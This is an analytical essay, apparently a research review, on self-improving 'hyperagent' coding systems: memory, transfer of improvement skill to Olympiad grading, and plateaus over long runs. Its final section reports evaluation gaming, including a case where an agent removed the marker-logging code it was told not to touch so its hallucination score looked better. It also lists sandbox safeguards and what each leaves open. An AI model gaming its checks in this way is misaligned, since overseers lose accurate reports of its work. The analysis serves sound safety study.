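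The effect is smaller in systems with several evolving parts. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) reports an average score of 70.2 over eight benchmarks for an agent that creates its own tools and helper agents. Removing its stored experience with tools lowered the score by 3.1 points, and removing its experience with helper agents lowered it by 4.7. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), removing memory lowered the average from 83.1 to 77.3. Replacing the system's rules for updating what it stores with a generic procedure lowered it further, to 73.4. How an agent decides what to store may therefore matter more than whether it has a memory.

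*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) is the closest match to the hyperagent's situation. In it, a meta agent improves the memory that another agent uses. Every run produced a memory that did better than the starting one on 86 tasks the meta agent had never seen. But one later version brought no clear gain, and according to the logs, the agent hadn't used it on any of the 86 tasks. It had used an earlier version from the same run 18.5 times per attempt. So the presence of a memory tool in a program's code doesn't show that the tool does anything. Anyone could run the same check on the public hyperagent logs.

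Memory can also do harm. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly condense their experience into written lessons. In one experiment, a coding agent had full control of its notes as it worked through a series of visual puzzles. The table gives the agent's accuracy with four models.

| Model | Without memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
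|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. The decline is probably exaggerated, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Still, two of the models ended ten points lower than they would have without memory, and only Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain.

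Zhang, Lin and colleagues trace the problem to how models rewrite their notes. Each time a model condenses them, it can lose details, merge lessons from different kinds of task, or drop the conditions under which a lesson holds. In most of their comparisons, keeping the raw records of past attempts worked about as well as the written lessons. DGM-H has some protection because its archive preserves the original results, and a meta agent can check a note against them.

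The archive doesn't protect against a wrong lesson that changes what later versions try. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a stored rule influences an agent's actions, and how the records of those actions then become the material for new rules. In the hyperagent's case, a meta agent that has read that "fair" makes reviewers lenient will probably avoid the word. If the lesson is wrong, the archive may never contain the result that would correct it.

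## The transfer test: did the meta agent get better at improving?

A rising task score doesn't show that the meta agent has gotten better at making improvements. The score measures only the task agent, and it can rise because the loop tries many edits and keeps the lucky ones, as Rong He's simulation of the DGM illustrated. The best score would therefore rise even if the meta agent's skill never changed.

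DGM-H did much better than its fixed-improver version on paper review and robot reward design, so its meta agents probably became more effective on those tasks. But they could have done so by collecting facts about the tasks. A meta agent whose prompt includes the fact that reviewers must answer "accept" or "reject" will fix a broken reviewer faster, without necessarily being better at improving anything else.

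Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore kept one kind of task out of the main runs and used it to test the meta agents that had evolved on the others. They froze each meta agent, gave it the unfamiliar task, and measured how much the task agent improved over 50 iterations.

### How imp@k works

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call their measure improvement@k, or imp@k. It needs a meta agent M, a starting task agent A, a search procedure G and a set of tasks T. M generates up to k new task agents from A and its descendants, and imp@k is the gain of the best one over A:

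imp@k(M, A, G, T) = max score(A′, T) − score(A, T)

The maximum is over the new task agents A′. If A scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.45, imp@50 is 0.25.

In the experiments, the researchers pick the agent with the best validation score and then look up its test score, so the choice doesn't depend on the test items. The formula, taken literally, picks the agent with the highest test score. This would reward luck, because the best of 50 noisy scores is usually too high.

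The search procedure is the fixed-improver version of DGM-H with a different meta agent, M. The loop restores M before every edit, so M does all the editing. For agents from the original DGM's line, the researchers used a fixed-improver version of the DGM, which keeps the DGM's handwritten instruction step.

The main weakness of imp@k is that it measures only the size of a gain. Suppose one meta agent raises a program's score from 0.0 to 0.25 by getting it to print valid answers that are only guesses, and another raises a good program's score from 0.60 to 0.70. The first meta agent has the higher imp@k, even though its edit may be a single line and the second agent's edit may be much harder to find. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it doesn't affect their comparisons, because every method starts from the same conditions and has the same number of iterations.

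That makes the comparisons fairer, but the size of the gain is still hard to interpret because every starting agent in these experiments scores at or near zero, where the first points are the easiest to get.

Like the main comparisons, the measure counts edits but not the resources they use. Each value comes from one meta agent paired with one starting program and one task, so it is weak evidence of how the same meta agent would do with other programs or tasks.

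### The new task: grading Olympiad solutions

The researchers chose IMO-GradingBench, a benchmark named after the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. The benchmark comes from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) and contains 1,000 AI-written solutions to Olympiad-level problems. Human experts scored each solution from 0 to 7, as at the IMO, and the benchmark groups those scores into four levels.

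| Level | Experts' points | Standard grade | Quality of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 7 | Complete and rigorous |
| Almost | 4–6 | 6 | Nearly correct, with minor errors |
| Partial | 1–3 | 1 | Mostly wrong, with some relevant results |
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 | Completely wrong or irrelevant |

In the hyperagent experiments, the task agent receives the problem, the solution to grade, a reference solution and the grading guidelines for that problem. It chooses one of the four levels, and its score is the share of solutions on which it agrees with the experts. OpenAI's o4-mini does the grading because the task needs mathematical reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edits the program. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues randomly drew 100 solutions for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing.

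Guessing at random would score about 0.25. Always giving the most common grade would do slightly better, since the researchers' results for each level imply that about 300 of the 1,000 solutions are correct and only about 160 are "almost".

The test solutions are new to the agent, but most of the problems aren't. All 1,000 solutions answer the same 30 problems, an average of about 33 solutions per problem, so a random training set of 100 will include nearly every problem. A meta agent could therefore write advice about particular problems into the grading prompt. The published prompts contain only general advice, so this may not have affected the results, but splitting the data by problem would have ensured that such advice couldn't help on the test.

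A perfect score isn't a realistic target, because experts also disagree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to 2025 US Olympiad problems and had two people grade each of the 48 results. The two graders gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. They would agree more often on a four-level scale, but probably not always.

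In that study, the two human graders reached 0.76 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while every AI model stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. With one attempt per solution, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.52, 0.59 or 0.64 depending on which of three published grading prompts it used. A meta agent that changes only the prompt can therefore affect the score, even once the program gives valid answers.

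### Choosing the hyperagents to transfer

Each of the five DGM-H runs on paper review and robot rewards left an archive of many versions, and the researchers took one from each. They call these transfer hyperagents. The version with the highest score would be a poor choice, because a good task agent can come with a bad meta agent. The researchers looked instead for versions whose descendants had improved on them, using a growth score:

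growth score = average over all descendants of (descendant's score − own score) × 0.6^d

Here d is the number of generations between the version and the descendant. A child's improvement counts at 60%, a grandchild's at 36% and a great-grandchild's at about 22%. The discount makes sense because a version's meta agent writes only its children, and the children's meta agents, which may be different, write the grandchildren.

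Suppose a version scores 0.4, its two children score 0.5 and 0.3, and it has one grandchild that scores 0.6.

| Descendant | Improvement | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First child | +0.1 | 0.6 | +0.060 |
| Second child | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.060 |
| Grandchild | +0.2 | 0.36 | +0.072 |

The contributions add up to 0.072, and dividing by the three descendants gives a growth score of 0.024. To reduce noise, the researchers considered only versions with at least three descendants, so this one would just qualify. They computed the scores on the source tasks, using validation results where available and training results otherwise.

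The growth score is biased toward versions that had a lot of room to improve. If a version scores zero because of a small bug, and its three children fix the bug and score 0.5, it gets a growth score of 0.30. That is more than twelve times the score in the example, for what may be a one-line repair. Noise adds to the problem, since if a version was unlucky in its own evaluation, its descendants will seem to have improved on it more than they did.

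These flaws can't have inflated the transfer results, because the researchers chose the hyperagents before testing them on math grading. At worst, the rule led them to pick weaker meta agents than they could have. Because they tested only one hyperagent from each run, the experiment doesn't show whether a high growth score identifies good improvers. Computing imp@50 for a sample of versions from the same archive would show whether it does.

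### The results

The researchers carried over each agent's entire code, including the task agent that had evolved for papers and robots. They ran every set-up five times. In the transfer set-ups, each run used an agent from a different source run. The table gives medians on the 100 test items, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Starting agent | Search procedure | Test score at the start | imp@50 |
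|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | DGM, fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) |
| Initial hyperagent | DGM-H, fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Agents from DGM-custom | DGM, fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.010) | 0.0 (0.0–0.010) |
| Transfer hyperagents | DGM-H, fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The transfer hyperagents started at zero, like the initial one, so their old task agents were no use for grading math without changes. Within 50 iterations they produced graders that agreed with the experts on about 63 of 100 solutions. The worst of the five runs reached 0.540, while the best of the five with the initial meta agent reached 0.130. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

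Five separate source runs each produced a meta agent that worked on the new task, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also conclude from the third row that the DGM doesn't learn a general ability to improve agents, and that DGM-custom's earlier success came from customizing it for each domain. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In its own runs, DGM-custom relied on an instruction prompt that included the task and the results. In the transfer test, the researchers ran its agents with what they call the DGM without self-improvement, which suggests that they used the original instruction step, with its questions about GitHub issues. If so, the agents were tested without the part of the system that identified what was going wrong.

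A coding agent that gets bad instructions will make bad edits no matter how skilled it is. A fairer test would have kept DGM-custom's instruction prompt and filled in a description of the grading task. DGM-custom might then have done well, as it did on paper review.

### Which half of the program carries the skill?

A transfer hyperagent differs from the initial one in both its meta agent and its task agent. The evolved meta agent might be better at editing, or the evolved task agent might be easier to improve, for example because it already handles badly formatted replies. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran another experiment to distinguish between these two explanations.

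The researchers could transfer the task agent and the meta agent separately because each version was built from a chain of patches, and every block of changed lines in a patch belongs to a particular file. To transfer only the task agent, they removed every block that changed the meta agent, which left an evolved task agent beside the original meta agent. To transfer only the meta agent, they removed every block that changed the task agent. They then ran all four combinations of original and evolved agents for 50 iterations with the meta agent frozen.

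| Transferred part | Median imp@50 | The five runs, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.000 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Only the task agent | 0.100 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.620 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

The meta agent accounts for essentially the whole effect. Transferring it alone works as well as transferring everything, with the same mean of 0.606. Transferring the task agent alone helped a lot in one run and little or not at all in the other four.

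The transfer test is the best evidence in the paper that hyperagents learn something about improving programs. The evolved meta agents tried to improve a plain task agent that none of them had recently been working on, for a kind of task they had never seen, and they could not edit themselves further. The test also changes one thing at a time, unlike the comparison between DGM-H and DGM-custom.

The test may not fully separate the two agents, because they share some code, such as the function that sends prompts to a model. The researchers describe removing changes to one agent or the other, so changes to shared code may have survived in both of the middle rows. If a hyperagent had made that function more reliable, the results in both rows would have improved. Shared changes can't explain much of the difference, though, because the median in the task agent's row is only 0.100.

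### How much of the gain is the answer format?

As on paper review, the initial task agent scores zero on math grading because its answers aren't in the required form. In one math-grading run, a transferred hyperagent that could keep editing itself fixed this in generation 3. It listed the grades with a definition of each, and according to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, this stopped the program from solving the problems when it should have been grading them.

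An imp@50 of 0.630 therefore reflects the meta agent getting the program to give valid grades, and may also reflect it making those grades more accurate than a simple prompt would. The published results don't separate the two effects, but they do provide some evidence.

The final scores of the 20 runs in the component experiment fell into two groups, with none in between. All ten runs with an evolved meta agent ended between 0.54 and 0.66. Nine of the ten runs with the original meta agent ended at 0.19 or below, and the other reached 0.56. This gap suggests a single obstacle that a run either overcomes or doesn't, since the scores would probably be spread more gradually if the evolved meta agents were better at many aspects of the job. The run that reached 0.56 with the original meta agent suggests that overcoming the obstacle leads to a score of about 0.55, even when an unskilled meta agent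 does it by luck.

O4-mini's grading accuracy without a hyperagent is another clue. Luong and colleagues tested it on the whole benchmark at its high reasoning setting, giving it only the problem and the proposed solution. It chose the right level 47.3% of the time. Their best result was 54.0%, from OpenAI's o3.

The 100 test items in the hyperagent experiments also seem easier than average. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran ProofAutoGrader, a grading prompt that Luong and colleagues wrote by hand, it scored 0.670 on those items and 0.561 on the full benchmark. If the easier sample raised a simple prompt's score by as much, o4-mini would score about 0.58 with that prompt and no evolution.

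On these figures, better grading would account for roughly 5 to 16 of the 63 points, and readable answers for the rest. The estimate is rough because the hyperagents' graders also had reference solutions and guidelines, which probably help, and their o4-mini may have used a different reasoning setting. The standard error of a single score on 100 test items is also almost 5 points. But the estimate is consistent with the gap between the runs and with the fact that none of the 20 runs matched the handwritten prompt's 0.670.

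Getting the format right is still an accomplishment for a meta agent that nobody told about the problem. To do it reliably, the meta agent has to check the program's output, notice that none of the answers counted, find out what the scoring code accepts, and change the prompt. These are the first steps in improving almost any program, and the original meta agent usually failed to complete them in 50 attempts.

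The initial meta agent was at a serious disadvantage because its one-line instruction doesn't mention past results. Some evolved meta agents had added past results to their own prompts, and that change alone might explain most of the transfer effect. If so, the reusable skill is reading the results before editing, and a programmer could have written that instruction in one sentence.

While every version scored zero, selection couldn't make up for the missing information, so the original meta agent had almost nothing to guide its search until it happened to produce a valid grade.

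Zhang, Zhao and colleagues credit memory and performance tracking for the transfer gains, but neither seems essential for fixing an answer format. They could matter more later in a run, when the remaining errors are harder to diagnose.

### How far the skill might reach

Math grading is a new subject for these meta agents, but it resembles paper review in most other ways. In both tasks, the program reads a long technical text and chooses from a short list of verdicts, and the score is the share of verdicts that match human ones. Both tasks also begin with the same failure. The results are in the same codebase, so a tool for reading old evaluations may work on the new task without changes.

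The new task is therefore fairly similar to the original ones, and it is the only one on which the experiment tests transfer. A meta agent that has learned to repair a program that reviews papers might be much less useful for improving one that plays a text-based game or searches the web. The repository already includes tasks of both kinds, and transfer from paper review and robot rewards to either would be stronger evidence that the skill is general.

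The experiment also had only five source runs, all of which began with the same program, evolved on the same pair of tasks and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for editing. It doesn't show whether an evolved meta agent would still be useful with another model. A newer model might read the results without being told to, which would raise the original meta agent's score and reduce the evolved one's advantage.

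The improvements that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe as "general and transferable" do transfer, and the component experiment shows convincingly that the meta agent is responsible. How general the improvements are remains open.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition to this test would be a strong meta agent written by hand, which an experienced programmer could do in an afternoon. It should contain only advice that applies to any program, with nothing about math or grading. Examples include reading the latest results, looking at several failures, finding their common cause, making one change and checking that the program still runs.

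A good experiment would compare four frozen meta agents:

- the original one
- the original one with a sentence added that gives the location of past results
- the handwritten one
- the evolved ones from the five source runs

Each would work from two starting programs. The first would be the initial task agent, which gives no valid grades. The second would be the same program with the four grades listed in its prompt, so it starts at perhaps 0.5.

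If the evolved meta agents have mainly learned to read results, the version with the added sentence should do about as well as they do from the first starting point, and none of the four should have much of an advantage from the second. If they have learned more than that, they should pull ahead from the second starting point, where the format is already fixed and further progress requires better grading. If they also beat the handwritten meta agent, evolution would have produced something that a competent programmer would not have thought to include.

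The differences from the second start would probably be small, so the test would need more than 100 items. The benchmark has about 700 solutions that aren't in any of the researchers' three sets. Using all of them would reduce the standard error from almost 5 points to less than 2. Repeating the experiment on a task unlike paper review would help even more.

By the researchers' estimates, each run would take at most about 27 million tokens, roughly a third of their estimate for one of the original runs on papers and robots. The 50 edits take about 16 million, and grading the training and validation solutions for every version would add at most 11 million. Every meta agent should also have the same token budget.

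## Whether gains build on gains over longer runs

The transfer test froze each meta agent and stopped after 50 iterations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues hope that as a hyperagent gets better at improving itself, it will use that skill to get better still, so that progress speeds up. To look for this, they ran the system on math grading for 200 iterations, the longest runs in the paper.

### Three claims that need different evidence

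A system can get better at its task, get better at improving itself, or improve at an ever faster rate without reaching a ceiling. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sets out the evidence needed to support claims of such improvement and checks what 114 studies of self-improving AI reported.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system improves | A higher score than the initial system's on tasks that played no part in the search |
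| Its improver improves | An earlier and a later improver start from the same program with the same budget, and the later one produces better programs |
| Improvement speeds up | A series of such comparisons in which the improver's advantage keeps growing, with the total cost |

Separate test tasks matter more in longer runs because every new version is another chance for a lucky score. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a loop tries 99 changes that make no difference, the best score will still be 2.5 standard deviations above the first on average, assuming the errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. For a grader that judges 100 math solutions with about 60% accuracy, that is about 12 percentage points. The real effect would be smaller, since every version grades the same solutions and their errors overlap. The hyperagent results avoid this problem because they come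 from test items that play no part in selection.

Evidence for the second claim is rare. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and with equal budgets. Chen and colleagues didn't count the hyperagent transfer test as such a comparison, because it moved the task agent along with the meta agent. But they closed their search in October 2026, before the revised hyperagent paper appeared. In the revised paper's component experiment, the original and evolved meta agents start with the same plain task agent and run for the same number of iterations. That seems to meet the requirement, apart from some shared code and possible differences in compute.

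The third claim needs more than one such comparison. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, lists a "two-round test" among the requirements for recursion. One round can show that an improver got better, but it takes at least two to show that the better improver then made a larger advance than the first.

For hyperagents, one could take the meta agents from iterations 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 of a long run and have each improve the same starting program. Gains of 10, 11, 13, 17 and 25 points would mean improvement was speeding up. Gains of 10, 18, 21, 22 and 22 would mean the meta agent had improved and then leveled off. With five repeats of 50 iterations each, the test would take at most about 675 million tokens, or eight times the estimate for one of the original runs on papers and robots. Even a clear speed-up would apply only to the period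 tested, since no finite experiment can rule out a ceiling.

### 200 iterations of math grading

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used the same growth score as before to choose transfer hyperagents from the earlier runs. This time the hyperagents could keep editing their own meta agents while they worked on math grading. After 200 iterations, their best graders had a median test score of 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720), compared with 0.610 (interval 0.510 to 0.680) for runs that started from the initial hyperagent.

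The difference is three solutions out of 100 and isn't statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that both ends of the interval are higher for the transfer hyperagents, and that each further point is harder to gain at this level than near zero. The second point is reasonable and would make a real three-point difference matter more, but it isn't evidence that the difference is real.

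The transfer hyperagents' own progress is more informative. With frozen meta agents, they reached 0.630 after 50 iterations. Runs with 150 more iterations, in which they could keep rewriting the meta agent, had a median only one point higher. These are separate sets of runs, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that continued self-editing helped.

The initial hyperagent made up nearly all of its deficit. Its median was zero after 50 iterations with a frozen meta agent and 0.610 after 200 iterations with self-editing. Either the extra iterations or the self-editing could account for this. A run of 200 iterations with the original meta agent frozen throughout would help separate the two.

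The equal iteration counts also leave out the 100 iterations of each source run. Those iterations require no extra work if someone has already evolved a hyperagent for another purpose. Otherwise, starting fresh on math grading gives nearly the same result with less work.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say these results support the possibility that gains compound, but the results are equally consistent with a simple head start.

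### How a large lead can disappear

A toy calculation shows why a better improver may have little to show for it at the end of a long run. It is only an illustration and isn't the paper's model. Suppose that no grader can score above 0.7, and that every program starts at zero. With each step, a weak improver closes 2% of the remaining distance to 0.7, and a strong improver closes 6%. After n steps, the score is:

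score = 0.7 × (1 − (1 − rate)^n)

| Steps | Weak improver (2%) | Strong improver (6%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.278 | 0.551 | 0.273 |
| 50 | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 0.607 | 0.699 | 0.091 |
| 200 | 0.688 | 0.700 | 0.012 |

The strong improver leads by 22 points after 50 steps but by about one point after 200. It is still three times as fast at that stage, but there is almost nothing left to gain.

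The number of steps to reach a given score would show the difference more clearly than the final score. In the example, the strong improver needs 32 steps to reach 0.6 and the weak one 97. The hyperagent logs are public, so anyone could count how many iterations each run took to reach, say, 0.55 on the validation items.

The calculation also shows why a flattening curve doesn't prove that the improver has stopped getting better. The weak improver adds 0.014 in its first step and only 0.002 in its 101st, though its skill hasn't changed. If it became twice as good at that point, it would still add less than 0.004 in that step.

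An improver can also seem to have gotten better when it hasn't. Chen and colleagues give the example of two programs that both score zero, where any improver gains 0.1 from one and 0.8 from the other. An improver that edits the easier program later in a run will show a larger gain without being more skilled. In math grading, a program that grades well but prints its answers in the wrong format is easy to improve. The scores from a single run can't separate the meta agent's skill from the state of the program it is editing, because the two change together.

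Real runs are less smooth than this, because fixing the answer format probably adds much of the score at once. The initial hyperagent may have caught up mainly because it eventually fixed the format, after which both groups were trying to improve graders that already worked.

### Improving a handmade grader

Another run avoided the format problem by starting from a grader that already worked. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used ProofAutoGrader, the handwritten grading prompt, as the task agent and paired it with a transferred meta agent. After 200 iterations, the best new grader scored 0.700 on the test items, against 0.670 for the original.

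Three solutions out of 100 would be weak evidence here too, so the researchers ran both graders on the full benchmark, where accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The percentages they report for each grade imply the following counts.

| Experts' grade | Solutions | ProofAutoGrader right | New grader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 275 | 257 |
| Almost | 162 | 13 | 43 |
| Partial | 238 | 47 | 72 |

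The new grader correctly graded 55 more solutions than ProofAutoGrader in the two middle grades, but 18 fewer among the fully correct solutions. The two did about equally well on incorrect solutions. ProofAutoGrader tended to give middling work the highest or lowest grade. It marked 98 of the 162 "almost" solutions as correct and 137 of the 238 "partial" ones as incorrect. The new grader reduced these numbers to 70 and 106.

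The changes to the prompt target these mistakes. Before giving zero points, the model must now list every milestone that earns partial credit under the grading guidelines and answer yes or no for each. A single yes guarantees at least one point. The prompt also sets stricter conditions for full marks. A later patch adds a warning that the grader marked partial solutions as incorrect 11 times in the latest evaluation. The meta agent had evidently looked at which grades the program confused, a more advanced diagnosis than noticing that no answer is valid.

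Some of the new advice is inaccurate. One patch includes an estimate that about 5% of solutions deserve "almost", but the experts gave that grade to 16% of those in the benchmark.

The mean error barely changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175. Accuracy counts all wrong grades the same, while mean error depends on how far off they are. Changing a grade from 0 to 1, or from 7 to 6, can make it correct while moving it by only one point. If the error is a fraction of the seven-point scale, as seems likely, the average grade was off by about 1.25 points before and 1.23 after. The gain in accuracy would be noticeable to someone who needs the exact grade, but probably not to someone who averages many grades.

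The gain in accuracy is probably real, but four points may overstate it. The full benchmark includes the 100 training and 100 validation solutions that guided the search. If the new grader gained ten points on those 200, that would account for 20 of the roughly 40 additional solutions it graded correctly. Scoring only the other 800 would measure the gain on solutions that didn't guide the search.

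This grader began as a detailed prompt that people wrote for this benchmark. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that the system produced it without domain-specific heuristics or handcrafted rules, but that is true only of the system's edits. The original prompt scored 0.670, higher than the median of either set of 200-iteration runs, so it makes sense to start from a good human solution when one exists.

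This run is the closest the paper comes to testing a transferred meta agent on a program whose format already works. But the researchers report no matching run with the original meta agent, so we can't tell whether the transferred one was responsible for the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have made similar edits with only the original one-line instruction, especially since ProofAutoGrader's prompt already describes what good grading requires.

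### Why progress levels off

In the revised paper, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible. A hyperagent that keeps working from the same 100 graded solutions eventually has little left to learn from them.

Noisy scoring probably contributes to the plateau. Suppose one version is truly two points better than another, and one is right and the other wrong on 20 of the 100 validation solutions. The better version would then score higher only about 59% of the time. Near the plateau, most useful edits are likely this small, so the loop often can't distinguish them from useless ones. More validation items would help, even if the tasks were of the same kind.

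The frozen model, o4-mini, may also limit the gains. It does all the grading, and some proofs may be too hard for it however good the prompt is. Running the best evolved graders with a stronger model would show how much of the plateau is due to o4-mini.

Gains also shrank in a system for reading electrocardiograms that Chen and colleagues cite. It gained 13.1, then 3.0, then 0.4 points on outside benchmarks in three successive rounds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more broadly that self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly if people can't scale up good feedback and evaluation fast enough. It also calls for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that relate progress to the resources put in. The hyperagent experiments are too short and too few to estimate such a law.

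Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose letting the tasks evolve with the agents, so that new tasks appear as old ones become easy. They also suggest letting hyperagents change the search strategy and the evaluation. Their last suggestion is to train on more kinds of task at once, to favor methods that work generally. This is the easiest to test because the evaluation can stay fixed.

Changing the tasks or the scoring would make progress harder to measure. If the tasks get harder, a constant score can hide improvement. A rising score may mean only that the scoring has become more lenient if the system can change it. The researchers would need to keep a fixed set of tasks outside the self-improvement loop and test successive versions of the system on it at regular intervals.

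### What the paper claims about unbounded improvement

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that, given appropriate tasks, DGM-H has the potential for "unbounded open-ended self-improvement". They kept this sentence in the revised paper, although they report the plateau in its appendix on limitations. They are more careful in the conclusion, where they write that the fixed tasks and search loop of this version "constrain truly unbounded progress". The plateau doesn't contradict the introduction, which is about what the design might do, but someone who reads only the introduction will think the experiments have shown more than they have. The paper doesn't seem to have any public peer reviews.

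In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field posted on 30 September 2026, Wu, Wen and colleagues conclude that existing studies don't yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". But they find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They name the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and independent validation as the main constraints.

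Hyperagents is one of the 20 works that the survey treats as representative, and its results fit the survey's verdict well. There is good evidence that the system improves, and good evidence from one kind of task that its meta agent also improves. Improvement slowed during the 200-iteration runs, which were the best opportunity to see it speed up.

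## Evaluation gaming, sandboxes and human oversight

The search relies on an evaluator, the code that scores each new version, and favors versions with high scores regardless of how they achieved them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent may exploit weaknesses in the scoring to raise its score without getting better at the real task. They call this evaluation gaming and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

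Gaming can happen by accident when an edit exploits a flaw in the evaluation, and selection will then spread that edit. Suppose an archive holds three paper reviewers, none of which has children. Two work as intended and score 0.65 and 0.62, while the third scores 0.95 because of a flaw in the scoring. Under the selection formulas, the third has a 63% chance of becoming the next parent. Once it has two children that inherit the exploit and the score, the two that work as intended have a combined chance of about 7% of being selected next.

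### Matching decisions without judging papers

In paper review, the score measures agreement with the conference's decisions, so anything that correlates with acceptance can raise it. Suppose half of the papers link to public code, and conferences accepted 65% of those and 35% of the rest. A program that accepts only the papers with links would be right 65% of the time without assessing the research, which would beat the 0.630 scored by the handmade reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2. If a conference used the program, authors would soon add links to all their papers, and it would stop working.

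The benchmark measures whether a program's decisions match human ones, so a program can score well by relying on such shortcuts. A high score therefore doesn't show that the program can judge research.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also warn that the system may amplify biases in its data. Suppose reviewers accepted 55% of papers on a fashionable topic and 45% of the others. A program given only the topic would be most accurate if it accepted all the fashionable papers and rejected all the others, which would widen the gap in acceptance rates from 10 percentage points to 100. The researchers also see a possible benefit, because such a program makes a hidden preference measurable, and the conference can then correct it. But someone would have to examine the program for such preferences, since its accuracy doesn't reveal them.

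### A gamed score in the DGM

Zhang, Hu and colleagues disclosed an actual case of evaluation gaming in 2025. They used the DGM to work on tool-use hallucination, a fault in which a model writes text that looks like the output of a tool it never ran. To detect this, they had the program add special markers whenever it really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text meant the model was imitating one. An agent could earn up to two points, one if the logs showed no hallucination and one if it used tools in every model call.

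One version reduced the problem somewhat and scored 1.67 without cheating. A later version scored highly by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions prohibited changing them. The detector then found no markers, but the underlying fault remained. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this objective hacking.

The instruction to leave the markers alone failed because nothing enforced it. DGM-H has better protection, since a script restores the scoring code after every editing session. But that wouldn't have been enough in this case if the detector had still relied on logs from code the agent could edit. In paper review and math grading, the scoring code receives only the agent's answer, so there is little to tamper with. Anyone who adds a new kind of task should check what information its score relies on and which code produces that information.

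### Do agents become less safe as they change?

Other researchers have measured how safety changes in agents that modify themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. All of them became less safe, and repeated measurements showed further declines as training continued.

That mechanism can't operate in hyperagents, because the models' weights stay frozen. But a hyperagent can still rewrite its prompts, tools and memory. None of the four task scores measures safety, so removing a precaution wouldn't hurt a version's chance of being selected, and might improve it if the precaution used up time.

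*SEABench* (2026) is closer to the hyperagent's situation, since it tests agents that change over long periods without retraining. It criticizes earlier work for comparing evolved agents with unevolved ones without showing that self-evolution caused the failures, rather than chance or some other factor. The hyperagent archives would be well suited to testing this. Researchers could run a safety test on every version in a lineage, find the patch after which failures begin, remove it and test again. They would need to repeat each test several times to rule out chance.

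Outsiders also pose a risk. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines how benchmarks they have tampered with could lead self-modifying coding agents, including the DGM, to produce insecure code.

### What each safeguard does

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran all their experiments under several safety measures.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
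| Docker containers with a restricted workspace | Generated code altering other files on the machine | Escape through a software flaw or a wrong setting |
| No general network access | Contact with outside websites | Misuse of the connections that the program needs |
| Limits on time, memory and computing | Endless loops and runaway costs | Harmful code that runs within the limits |
| Restored scoring code | Edits that make the scoring more lenient | Flaws that the scoring already had |
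| Hidden test tasks | Copying the test answers | Gaming of the training score |
| Full public logs | Changes that nobody can trace | Problems that nobody looks for |
| Human oversight | A run continuing after someone sees a problem | Problems that people miss or see too late |

The container and the network restriction protect the outside world only during a run. Someone could later copy an evolved agent out of the container and use it elsewhere without those protections. The researchers have released their best math grader for others to build on. This poses little risk because its code is mostly a grading prompt, but an evolved agent that sends email or manages servers would need its own safety review before anyone used it outside the container.

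Hidden test tasks are the main defense against misleading results, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that hiding them "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy", meaning the training score that stands in for the real goal. The hidden test can detect only some kinds of gaming. If an agent has memorized the decisions on its 100 training papers, its score will drop on new papers. But if it accepts every paper with a link to code, the trick will work just as well on the test papers, because they come from the same conferences.

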